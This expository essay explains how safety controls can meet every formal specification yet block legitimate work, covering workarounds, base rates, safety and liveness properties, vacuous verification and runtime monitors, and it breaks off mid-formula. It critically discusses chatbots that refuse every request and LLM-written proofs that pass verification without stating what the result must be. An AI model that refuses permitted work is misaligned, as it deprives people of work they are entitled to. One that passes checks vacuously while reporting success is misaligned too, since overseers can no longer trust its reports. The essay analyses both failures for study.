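# Safety measures that pass every formal check yet leave systems unusable

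## Controls, specifications and the cost of an unusable system

A control is any rule, check, warning, filter or block that people add to a system to prevent harm. Examples include passwords, the warnings that pop up when a doctor prescribes a drug, and the filters that stop an AI chatbot from answering certain questions. Engineers and auditors judge a control against a specification, the written list of properties that the system must have. Some controls satisfy every item on the list and still keep people from doing the work the system exists to support. This is a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because people who cannot do their jobs with a control in place often find a way around it.

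Take an invented example. A company orders a new lock for its office door, and the specification has one line: the door must never open to an intruder. The installer delivers a door that never opens to anybody. An inspector can send as many pretend intruders at it as the budget allows, and it will pass every time. (Formal verification, the mathematical checking of systems against specifications, has names for the gap: the list contains a safety property, that something bad never happens, and lacks a liveness property, that something good eventually does.)

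Lost usefulness is the legitimate work that a control prevents, delays or makes worse. On the first morning at this office, all the work is lost. But the staff will not stand on the pavement for long. Somebody wedges the fire exit open with a chair, which is a workaround, a way of getting the job done that avoids or defeats a control. Others go to a café and open client files on its public network. This is displacement, the movement of blocked users to another tool or method, which may be less safe. The front door still passes inspection, but an intruder can now walk in through the fire exit or steal the files at the café.

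### Four forms of loss

Most controls let most work through, so the loss they cause is usually harder to notice than a complete block. It takes four forms: outright refusal, delay, repeated effort and a worse result.

Hospital software has caused the first three of these problems. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, followed nurses who gave out medicines through electronic record systems at two Australian hospitals. Refusal occurred when a nurse could not override the scheduled time of a daily drug, and a doctor sometimes had to enter a new urgent order to get it to the patient. Delay occurred at one hospital because opening a patient's medication record locked out every other user until the first had finished. The same hospital's system logged nurses out automatically in under ten minutes, so they had to sign in repeatedly. A worse result is easier to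 picture with the office door, where the client meeting starts on time but in the lobby, without the drawings that everyone came to discuss.

Some of these losses are easier to detect than others. A log records refusals, and timing the job reveals delay. Repeated effort looks like ordinary activity, since the tenth login of a shift resembles the first. A worse result looks like success to anyone who does not know that a better one was possible. An evaluation that counts only refusals will therefore understate the loss, and a designer can lower the count by turning refusals into delay, repeated effort or worse results.

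### False alarms when harm is rare

A control that sorts harmful actions from harmless ones can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless action that the control flags or blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. The sealed door has no false negatives because it lets no one in, but every harmless attempt by an employee to enter is a false positive.

The share of alarms that are true, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from Germany's public health institute about rapid Covid tests. The test flags 80% of infected people and wrongly flags 2% of uninfected people. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, the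 test flags 4 of them and about 200 of the 9,995 uninfected people, so its PPV is about 2%. If 1,000 people in 10,000 are infected, the same test gives 800 true positives and 180 false ones, and its PPV is about 82%.

If the first set of figures applied to the office door, 5 of 10,000 arrivals would be intruders, and a lock as accurate as the test would turn away 4 of them and about 200 members of staff. It would wrongly stop only 2% of staff, yet 98% of the people it stopped would be staff.

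In symbols, with π for the base rate, s for the share of harmful cases that the control flags and q for the share of harmless cases that it flags:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) rearranges this formula to find the likelihood ratio, s divided by q, that a control would need. At a base rate of 1%, a flag is right half the time only if a harmful case is 99 times as likely to trigger it as a harmless one. The rapid test has a ratio of 40. Pollanen studies the tools that US courts use to predict which defendants will be arrested for a violent offence before trial, where the base rate is typically 2–5%. At 3%, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for its flags to be right half the time, and published evaluations put current tools at roughly 2 to 6.

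Designers also cannot fix this by converting the scores to better-calibrated probabilities, because the ranking of cases stays the same, and so the likelihood ratio at each cut-off does too. They can set a stricter cut-off for raising the alarm, but then more of the harmful cases get through.

People who write and approve specifications may well miss all this. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students, and between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence. The study used a small online sample, but its results agree with decades of earlier findings.

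A control with a low PPV can still be worth using. If a false alarm leads only to a second look and a miss leads to a death, fifty false alarms for every true one may be acceptable. But when harm is rare, nearly everyone a control stops may be harmless, even if the control is quite accurate. Whether the control is worthwhile therefore depends a good deal on how harmless people react to being stopped.

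### Early statements of the problem

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems," a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists eight design principles, including the now standard advice to give each user and program no more access than the job requires. The eighth, psychological acceptability, calls for an interface easy enough that people routinely apply the protection correctly, and for a mechanism that matches the users' own picture of what they are trying to protect. This principle treats ease of use as a condition of security, because a protection that people misapply or skip does not work.

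Smith (2012) reviewed all eight principles and judged that five still thrived but that this one was "honored more in breach than observance", with passwords as the standing example. In a 2009 textbook, Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek restated the principle as "least astonishment". Smith thought the new wording clearer but noted that passwords might barely satisfy it, because they still bother users but no longer surprise them. Taken literally, the newer version drops some of the older one's concern with effort, since a control can be unsurprising and still take up a lot of a user's time.

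The original idea appears in the catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, under the entry *Insufficient Psychological Acceptability*. The entry covers any protection mechanism so difficult or inconvenient that users with no ill intent disable or bypass it. MITRE attributes the fault to the product, though an angry administrator might blame the user. One of the entry's examples is requiring a complex, frequently changing password for access to a black-and-white printer.

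Users with no ill intent may defeat a protection because it gets in the way of their work. The design researcher Don Norman made this argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), a note to the RISKS Digest, an online forum on the hazards of computing. He was building on Scott Sagan's three reasons why extra guards might leave nuclear sites less secure. Backups can all fail from one cause, people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too, and people who feel protected take more risks. Norman added the "Dedicated Worker problem", in which the most dedicated workers defeat security requirements that hinder them. They prop locked doors open with waste baskets, and they write down long passwords and post them within easy reach. Norman considers this close to rational, because a breach is only a risk, and usually a remote one, while the deadline is real.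 More training helps but will not solve the problem, since these workers are often among the best motivated in the organisation.

Norman (2010), in *When Security Gets in the Way*, describes security experts bypassing a control at a conference on usable security at Google's campus. The auditorium was open to the public, but the toilets were in the badge-controlled part of the building, so the participants propped the connecting door open with a brick.

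That is a good anecdote, but Debono and colleagues have something closer to evidence. They drew on observation of 91 shifts, interviews and focus groups, with 113 participants in total. They saw workarounds routinely, and nurses described them both as the mark of an expert nurse and as unsafe rule-breaking. This fits Norman's picture of the conscientious rule-breaker. But the researchers also cite work linking workarounds to burnout and emotional exhaustion, so the person wedging the door may be devoted to the job, exhausted by it, or both. Their study did not rank nurses by dedication, so Norman's claim about the *most* dedicated workers remains a plausible conjecture.

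### How a gap in the specification can change the risk

The sealed office door and the cases from military computing, hospitals and AI follow the same sequence. The specification omits usefulness, and a control that satisfies it blocks or burdens legitimate work. People then respond, and the real risk changes. Each step is a separate factual claim that can turn out false, so the first step does not make the rest inevitable.

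Security requirements often include usefulness, at least in part. Most definitions of *security control* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe a safeguard that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Availability means that authorised users can reach the system when they need it, so a control that locks everyone out fails that test. But availability is narrower than usefulness. A server that answers every login within a second is fully available even if a nurse must log in forty times a shift. Companies also have institutional reasons to leave out the rest of usefulness. Richard Lewis, a consultant who wrote to Norman about the 2010 column, pointed out that companies tend to give all responsibility for security to one officer, who takes the blame for a breach. That gives the officer a strong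 reason to choose a lockdown.

A control may also add no burden. Norman observes that a more secure lock is no harder to operate than a cheap one, and that people put up with locks on their houses and cars because the need seems real and the effort reasonable. A specification that doesn't mention usefulness can still produce a usable control, by luck or by good design.

People will put only so much effort into following rules, but not everyone reaches that limit, and not everyone who reaches it cheats. On some of the wards that Debono and colleagues studied, workarounds were frowned on. Nurses from elsewhere remarked that the staff of one such ward often worked through their breaks and stayed late. The control held there, but it took up the staff's own time. Obedience can also do damage. Norman once came across a computer that lacked essential security patches because its user had taken warnings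 about pop-up windows so seriously that they refused every request, including requests to install patches.

The evidence is thinnest on how workarounds affect risk. Some cancel a control outright. Norman mentions a lost hard drive whose owner had encrypted it and then taped the password to the case. Others reduce one risk but increase another. A nurse in the Australian study left the computer trolley at the door of an infectious patient's room to avoid spreading resistant bacteria, and accepted a greater chance of a medication mix-up. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013), an earlier review of 58 studies, concluded that workarounds can both undermine and improve patient safety, and that few researchers had measured their impact. The number of workarounds is therefore a poor measure of how many injuries occur.

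A safety rule may cause more deaths than it prevents if it pushes people towards a more dangerous alternative. US airlines let children under two travel free on an adult's lap, and a rule requiring child seats would oblige parents to buy another ticket. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees that an infant is safer in the seat. However, the FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) calculated that the rule would raise the cost of the average affected family's trip by 45%, and assumed that some families would drive instead. The share switching would be a third for trips under 500 miles, falling to 5% for trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles and none for longer ones, or about 14% overall. The report estimated that the extra driving would cause 72 more deaths over ten years, while the rule would save perhaps one infant.

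The 72 deaths are a model's estimate based on assumed diversion rates, and the analysts concede that the true sensitivity to price is not well established. The conclusion is still more robust than this uncertainty suggests. With the FAA's other figures unchanged, deaths on the road would fall to one only if the share of families switching to driving fell to about one in 500.

Research on crime prevention provides contrary evidence. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found that displacement, in which crime merely moves elsewhere, was the exception, despite what many people expect. Where it did occur, it was on average smaller than the gain from the measure. Offenders differ from legitimate users, since a thwarted burglar may give up while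 an employee locked out of the office still has a job to do. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume displacement in any setting where nobody has looked for it.

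## Why a system that does nothing passes every safety check

The sealed office door passed inspection because its specification contained only a prohibition. Computer scientists can prove that a system that does nothing will likewise satisfy almost any list of prohibitions. The proof requires precise definitions of a system's behavior and of what it means to satisfy a requirement.

In that account, a run of a system is an execution, an endless sequence of states. Each state records everything that matters at one moment, which for the door means whether it is open and who is standing in front of it. If the system stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of all executions that meet some requirement. For example, "The door never opens to an intruder" is the set of all sequences in which no state has the door open with an intruder in front of it. A system satisfies a property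 when every execution it can produce belongs to the set.

### Safety and liveness

Programs that run several processes at once can interleave their steps in too many orders to test them all. While looking for ways to prove that such programs work, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport divided their requirements into two classes. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defined a safety property as a requirement that something will not happen, and a liveness property as a requirement that something must happen.

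Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, explains that he was generalising two properties that Robert Floyd had proved about ordinary programs in 1967. The first is that if a program stops, its answer is correct, and the second is that it does stop. A program that runs for ever without answering satisfies the first property because it never stops with a wrong answer.

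The definitions stayed informal until the mid-1980s. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, wrote them in symbols. Let $S$ be the set of states, $S^{*}$ the finite sequences of states and $S^{\omega}$ the infinite ones, and let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ states of an execution $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if and only if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^{\omega}:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta \in S^{\omega}:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

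If an execution breaks the requirement, there is a point by which it has done so, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Once the door has opened to an intruder, keeping it shut from then on doesn't undo the violation.

$P$ is a liveness property if and only if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^{*}\ \ \exists \beta \in S^{\omega}:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

A requirement is a liveness property if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still meet it. One example is "every employee who arrives eventually gets in". However long an employee has waited, the door might still open. So no finite record can prove that a system has violated a liveness property.

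### The do-nothing argument

The argument is easiest with the definition in Lamport's *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (2019), which considers only properties for which repeating a state makes no difference. An execution then satisfies a safety property exactly when every finite beginning of it does. A finite beginning satisfies the property when repeating its last state forever produces an execution that satisfies the property. Let $P$ be any safety property and $s_0$ any starting state that does not already violate it.

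1. Since $s_0$ does not violate $P$, at least one execution that starts from $s_0$ satisfies $P$.
2. Every finite beginning of that execution therefore satisfies $P$, including the shortest one, which is $s_0$ alone.
3. By definition, $s_0$ alone satisfies $P$ only if the frozen execution $s_0, s_0, s_0, \dots$ does.
4. A system that halts at once has only this execution, so it satisfies $P$.

These steps hold whatever $P$ prohibits. By the same reasoning, a system that behaves acceptably for a while and then stops at any point still satisfies $P$. If the states record only what the system controls, the reasoning also covers a system that ignores all its input, such as a door that never changes as people come and go outside.

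A system that does nothing always passes prohibitions on its own actions, such as opening a door, releasing a file or answering a question, and rules about access and disclosure are mostly of this kind. It can still violate other prohibitions. An alarm that ignores smoke violates the rule "The alarm is never silent while there is smoke", because smoke is part of the state and can appear without any action by the alarm. For this reason, Lamport (2025) writes in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that a program that does nothing satisfies *most* safety properties.

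A control can also leave the system running but remove some of its options. If every execution of the system belongs to $P$, then the executions that remain under the control also belong to $P$. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) restates a more general theorem. If one model can match every behaviour of another, then any requirement on *all* paths that holds for the first also holds for the second. So a designer can keep deleting behaviour without ever breaking a safety property that held at the start.

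Deleting executions doesn't break liveness properties, because if all of a system's executions are in a set $P$, any subset of them is too. Liveness fails when a control cuts an execution short, as a monitor does when it halts a program at the first suspicious step, because the shortened execution is a new one that the original system might never have produced. The sealed door violates the requirement that every employee who arrives eventually gets in, since employees arrive and then wait forever. But if the company also closes the street, nobody arrives, and the requirement holds again.

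### Every requirement has two parts

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program stops with the correct answer" combines the safety property "it never stops with a wrong answer" and the liveness property "it stops".

The proof is short. Let $\bar{P}$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ be the set of all executions except those that are in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. Then

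$$P = \bar{P} \cap L$$

because $L$ leaves out exactly the executions that $\bar{P}$ has in excess. It remains to show that $L$ is a liveness property. Suppose it were not. Then some finite beginning would have no continuation in $L$, so all its continuations would lie in $\bar{P}$ but outside $P$. Removing them from $\bar{P}$ would give a smaller safety property that still contained $P$, and $\bar{P}$ was supposed to be the smallest.

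A specification made only of prohibitions is itself a safety property, because the intersection of any number of safety properties is a safety property. The smallest safety property that contains the specification is therefore the specification itself. This leaves no excess executions to rule out, so the liveness part, $L$, is the set of all executions. Every system satisfies it, including one that never moves. Adding more prohibitions on what the door may do can rule out more misbehaviour, but it can't require the door to let anyone into the office.

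### Vacuous passes

The obvious remedy is to add a liveness property. A standard example is "every request is eventually granted", which engineers write in temporal logic as

$$G(\textit{request} \rightarrow F\,\textit{grant})$$

where $G$ means "at every moment from now on" and $F$ means "at some moment from now on". Consider a model in which no request ever occurs. The formula is true of it, since there is no request that goes without a grant. This is a vacuous pass, a check that succeeds only because the situation it tests never arises. A company whose rule is that somebody must answer every ring of the doorbell can comply by removing the doorbell.

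Accidental vacuous passes are also common. Hardware engineers use model checkers, programs that determine whether a model of a design satisfies a formula in every possible execution. In 1997, researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, quote the finding, as do Gurfinkel and Chechik. The IBM team added that these passes *always* pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20% figure comes from one laboratory's experience, so it shouldn't be applied to other fields, but it shows that vacuous passes were common even among specialists with good tools.

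Tools detect vacuity by altering the formula. The example is equivalent to

$$G(\neg\textit{request} \lor F\,\textit{grant})$$

The tool replaces one part at a time with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy, which is "false" for a part under an even number of negations and "true" for a part under an odd number. Replacing *grant* with "false" leaves $G\,\neg\textit{request}$, "no request ever occurs", which the office without a doorbell satisfies. Replacing *request* with "true" leaves $G\,F\,\textit{grant}$, "there is always another grant to come", which a door satisfies if it opens every minute whether or not anybody rings. If the model satisfies one of these harder formulas, the replaced part played no role in the original pass, and the engineer knows which part to examine.

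For common temporal logics, the check has no higher worst-case complexity than model checking itself. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that supervises AI agents, reports that the check has become a standard step in commercial model checkers. It also notes that no such tool exists for the hand-written checks that decide whether an agent has finished its task.

Ordinary tests can also pass vacuously, because the situation they are meant to check never arises. Ball and Kupferman distinguish cases where the system can never produce that situation from cases where the chosen tests never produce it. More tests will fix only the second problem. Lamport recommends a cruder precaution, which is to confirm that the desired event is possible. The engineer asks the checker to verify that the event never happens, hoping it will find a counterexample. Lamport especially advises this when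 a design has passed its safety checks after few corrections.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

The problem now also arises when language models write a program and its specification together. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The paper's benchmark includes 182 cases in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, in which the specification deliberately differs from the plain-English requirement. All 182 pass verification, as the benchmark's design required, so they show that a verifier can't catch such mismatches, but not how common they are.

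*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method in which a model writes Dafny code that a tool then translates into Python. On a set of short programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples. Of the accepted samples, 94.7% stated no postcondition, which is the part of a specification that describes what the result must be. Dafny still proved other things about them, such as that the code terminates. The method was also never meant to prove general correctness, and it checked expected results for particular inputs when the program ran. But with so few postconditions, it is misleading to report "99% verified" as a measure of correctness.

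Contradictory assumptions can also make a proof meaningless, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a machine-written theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The theorem passed a faithfulness check that translated it back into English, but its hypotheses could not all be true together. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still succeeds. This applies the older test of replacing *grant* with "false" to mathematics.

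Altering the formula will not expose every weak specification. "The output is in increasing order" is not vacuous for a program that sorts, but an empty list also satisfies it. One remedy is to alter the system instead. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, planted faults in hardware designs and counted how many the machine-written checks detected. The checks detected at least 90% of the valid faults in six of seven designs, but 36.8% in the seventh, partly because some of the planted timing changes had no visible effect within the steps that the tool examined. Amster and colleagues instead use one model to put the specification into plain English without access to the original requirement, and a second model to compare that text with the requirement. On the Dafny examples, this raised the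 average detection rate for matching and mismatched pairs to 93.1%, from 84.0% with a single model given the specification and the requirement together.

### "Eventually" and deadlines

Even if requests do occur and the system eventually grants every one, a grant may take a hundred years. *From Liveness to Promptness* observes that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some limit", although the logic sets no limit. Lamport says, "In theory, liveness is useless; but in practice it's useful." A program that never finishes cannot finish in time, and proving that a program does finish shows the engineer what it has to do first, which helps in judging how long it will take. But a proof of liveness still doesn't limit how long an employee waits outside.

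With a deadline, a safety check can catch a system that does nothing. If a door must open to every employee within ten seconds, a finite record of an employee still waiting after eleven seconds proves a violation, because nothing later can repair it. The requirement is therefore a safety property. Henzinger (1992) noted this shift from liveness to safety in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* and proposed defining the two kinds of property relative to a condition such as the progress of time.

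A deadline is a safety property, yet the sealed door violates it because the clock keeps running while the door does nothing. A requirement can mention ten seconds only if the state includes the time, which, like smoke, is part of the environment. If the clock froze too, the ten seconds would never elapse and the door would not miss the deadline, so a specification with deadlines must also assume that time keeps passing. That assumption alone is not enough, because the clock could advance forever in shrinking steps, to a half, two thirds and then three quarters of a second, without reaching a full second. Lamport therefore adds a separate requirement that time eventually exceeds every bound.

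Whether inaction violates a requirement matters more than the requirement's formal class. A system that does nothing will miss a deadline, and an ordinary log can show that it did. But a deadline is only as useful as its definition of success. A chatbot that instantly refuses every request meets any deadline for a reply.

A specification could cover most of the ways that systems in hospitals and offices lose usefulness. It could require that every employee gets in, which rules out refusal, and set a time limit, which rules out long delays. To limit repeated effort, it might require that no nurse has to sign in more than five times a shift, which a counter can check. Worse results are harder to rule out, because somebody must first describe a good one. In the sorting example, that took an extra line requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. Lamport calls the match between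 a formal description and what people want from it "accuracy", and holds that nobody can define it formally, because nobody can formally define what people want. A verifier can't detect that the limit on nurses' logins is missing, so someone who knows the ward has to write it.

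## Formal rules that stop a control from blocking harmless behaviour

A specification can list the useful things a system must still do, but somebody has to think of each one. Computer scientists have also tried a more general approach, requiring the mechanism that enforces a specification to leave all harmless behaviour alone.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

Many controls watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules such monitors can enforce. One example is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor is an automaton, a machine that reads one action at a time and moves between a few states, in this case "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where it allows every action, and switches to "file read" when the program reads a file. From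 then on, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message. This kind of monitor is now called a truncation automaton, because the only change it can make to a sequence of actions is to cut it short.

The rule about files and messages is meant to keep the contents of files from leaking, but it also stops a program that reads a file and then sends a message about lunch. Schneider showed that no monitor of this kind can enforce this goal exactly. Whether a message leaks information depends partly on what the program would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor can observe only one run. Designers therefore substitute a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce, which also blocks some harmless messages.

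### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described monitors with more powers. An edit automaton can end the program, suppress a single action while the program carries on, or insert actions of its own. The paper also sets two requirements for any enforcement mechanism. Soundness means that whatever comes out obeys the policy. Transparency means that a sequence that already obeys the policy comes out with its meaning unchanged. If $P(\sigma)$ means that the sequence $\sigma$ obeys the policy, and $A(\sigma)$ is what the mechanism lets out when the program attempts $\sigma$, then for every $\sigma$:

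$$\text{soundness: } P(A(\sigma)) \qquad\qquad \text{transparency: } P(\sigma) \Rightarrow A(\sigma) \cong \sigma$$

The sign $\cong$ stands for an equivalence that the designer defines for each system. For example, closing a file twice may count as equivalent to closing it once.

Soundness requires only that whatever a mechanism outputs obeys the policy, so it would allow an office door that is sealed shut. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a mechanism can enforce any property in this sense by outputting nothing at all. Transparency also requires the mechanism to leave behaviour that already obeys the policy unchanged. This rules out the sealed door, because an employee who walks up and goes in has broken no rule and must be let through.

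The paper's main example is a market where customers may take apples and pay for them in either order, but must pay for all the apples they take. Suppose a customer takes one apple and then pays for it, written take(1), pay(1). A truncation automaton must either allow the first action or halt. If it allows the action, the customer may leave without paying, which breaks the policy. If it halts, it cuts off a sequence that was about to become valid. An edit automaton can instead hold back the first action until the customer pays, then release both actions together. If the customer never pays, it never releases the first action.

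Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any policy on finite sequences that a computer can check, by suppressing every action until the sequence so far is valid and then releasing it. Their definition of equivalence compares outputs but ignores timing, so a customer who waits an hour for an apple counts as unaffected. For interactive programs, they give a stricter definition, under which each action in a valid sequence must go through before the monitor considers the next. Under that definition, if the program can attempt its actions in any order, edit automata can enforce only safety properties, exactly like truncation automata. Monitors also have practical limits. For example, a monitor can't insert an action that needs a password it doesn't have.

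Transparency also catches less extreme overblocking. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) discusses a server that should answer each request before it accepts another. One monitor suppresses all requests. Another suppresses only those that arrive while an earlier request is still waiting. Both prevent unanswered requests from piling up, but the first would also cut off a server that had been answering every request properly.

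### How much of a bad execution to throw away

Transparency protects only sequences that are valid from start to finish. Bielova and Massacci (2008) encountered this limit in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* when they tried, as an exercise, to use the general theorem to prove that the apple-market automaton enforced its policy. They couldn't, because the automaton Ligatti and colleagues had drawn for the market differed from the one their theorem would build.

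On the valid sequence take(1), pay(1), both automata release the apple and the payment. They differ when a customer takes one apple, browses without paying, and then pays for two apples and takes them. Bielova and Massacci expected a warning about the unpaid apple, followed by the browsing and the honest purchase. The drawn automaton output the warning and the purchase but dropped the browsing. The automaton built from the theorem output nothing, because it releases only the longest beginning of a sequence that obeys the policy, and no beginning that includes the unpaid apple does. In a hospital, a monitor built that way could hold back every later drug request from every doctor because one doctor left out a protocol number.

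In *Iterative enforcement by suppression*, Bielova and Massacci (2012) make the general objection that soundness and transparency can't distinguish a mechanism that makes a small change to a bad execution from one that drops all of it. Their remedy is to treat an execution as a series of repeated rounds and remove only the bad rounds.

Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023) show in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* that formal rules can permit strange corrections. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it closes all but the last. A monitor could close that file or delete its opening, but it could also delete every file operation that the program had carried out correctly, or replace the entire run with an unrelated valid one. Their system generates the corrections a monitor can make, discards those that break the policy, and uses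 a ranking supplied by the user to choose the best of the rest. Somebody still has to specify what is useful, although a ranking covers more cases than a list of required actions would.

Blocking bad commands may not be enough in machinery, because the plant still needs some command. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) designed monitors called edit automata for the small computers that run pumps and valves. When malware has corrupted a controller, the monitor can issue correct commands itself. They require the monitor to be sound and transparent, and never to introduce a deadlock.

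### Supervisors that restrict as little as possible

Control engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys a theory in which a supervisor follows the events in a factory or network and can disable some of them, but not others, such as a machine breaking down. Wonham, Cai and Rudie recall in their history of the field, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018), that disabling everything possible was often a formally correct but trivial solution. The theory therefore also had to require that the supervisor leave the system as much freedom as the specification allowed.

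Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues (2020), in *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors*, give the four requirements in their current form:

- Safety: everything that can happen under supervision satisfies the requirements.
- Controllability: the supervisor never disables an uncontrollable event.
- Nonblocking: from every state the system can reach, it can still get to a marked state, which usually represents a finished task.
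- Maximal permissiveness: the supervisor restricts nothing beyond what the other three requirements make necessary.

Nonblocking is weaker than it may look. It keeps the finish within reach but doesn't make anything happen.

A hypothetical example of a delivery robot illustrates how to compute such a supervisor. The robot carries parcels along a corridor and can also go down a ramp too steep for it to climb back up.

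| State | Event | Next state | Can the supervisor disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | robot sets out | Corridor | yes |
| Corridor | robot turns back | Base | yes |
| Corridor | robot descends the ramp | Landing | yes |
| Landing | robot enters the lobby | Lobby | yes |
| Lobby | robot goes home | Base | yes |
| Lobby | person steps in its way | Collision | no |
| Collision | staff carry it home | Base | no |

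The robot must never reach Collision. Base is the marked state because a round ends there. The method deletes states until no more need to be deleted.

1. Delete Collision, which the rule forbids.
2. Delete Lobby, because a person may step out there and the supervisor can't prevent it.
3. Delete Landing. Its only exit led to Lobby, so a robot there could never finish its round.
4. Check what remains. Base and Corridor lead to each other, and the only way out of the pair is the ramp, which the supervisor can disable. So the process stops.

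The least restrictive safe supervisor disables one event, the descent of the ramp, and allows all others. The rule "never enter the lobby" is also safe, but it strands the robot at the bottom of the ramp. Maximal permissiveness is the only requirement that excludes a supervisor that keeps the robot at Base forever. Such a supervisor would satisfy safety and controllability, and it would also satisfy nonblocking because Base counts as finished.

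If the supervisor can observe every event, there is always a single best answer. Let $L$ be the set of event sequences that are physically possible, $\overline{K}$ the permitted sequences together with all their beginnings, and $\Sigma_u$ the uncontrollable events. Ramadge and Wonham call $K$ controllable when

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

If an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the longer sequence must also be permitted. If two sets of sequences both meet this condition, so does their union, because the longer sequence stays in the same set as the sequence it extends. The union of all acceptable sets is therefore the largest acceptable set.

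When a supervisor cannot observe some events, there may be no single most permissive way to keep the system safe. Suppose a cleaner sometimes polishes the ramp, descending a polished ramp is dangerous, and no sensor reports the polishing. The supervisor can ban polishing and allow descents, or allow polishing and ban descents. Neither option is more permissive than the other, and allowing both is unsafe, so somebody has to choose whose work to block.

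Controls can also block a system together when none of them does so alone. Suppose a facilities manager adds a rule that the robot may not turn round in the corridor. With only this rule, the robot can still get home by the ramp and the lobby. But the collision supervisor has closed the ramp, so the robot sets out once and never returns. Ramadge and Wonham give a test for such conflicts, but it only works on both rules together, and testing each one separately won't find the problem.

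Maximal permissiveness is also a weaker guarantee than transparency. On most days a trip through the lobby would do no harm because nobody would step in the robot's way, but the supervisor can't know in advance which days those are. It blocks harmless trips because its powers are limited. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends those powers by letting a supervisor force certain events before an uncontrollable one can happen. If the robot could always be out of the lobby before anyone reached it, the supervisor could reopen the ramp.

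### Crowds and traffic

*Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, describes planners for robots in crowds that predict where each pedestrian will walk and look for a path that avoids all the predictions. Uncertainty about each person grows with time, so the areas to avoid spread until they cover every way forward. The robot then stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem.

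Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts of individual people wouldn't solve the problem, since even perfect forecasts may leave no gap in a dense enough crowd. People get through crowds because they make room for each other. The researchers therefore had the robot predict everyone's path together, including its own, and give more weight to combinations of paths in which the people and the robot all adjust a little to keep apart.

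*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports 488 runs of a robot moving through crowds. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. In these tests, a planner that had no model of cooperation, and so assumed nobody would make way, behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

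In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They require the rules to be sound, meaning faithful to how people understand a driver's duty of care, and useful, meaning that a car following them can drive with some agility and doesn't hold up traffic. Their example of a rule that isn't useful is one that lets a car change lanes only if no other driver would have to adjust at all. A car following that rule might never merge in heavy traffic.

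The rule for following another car shows where the usefulness comes from. Let the rear car travel at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear driver takes time $\rho$ to react, may accelerate at up to $a$ meanwhile, and then brakes at $b$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $B$. The minimum safe gap, or zero if the result is negative, is

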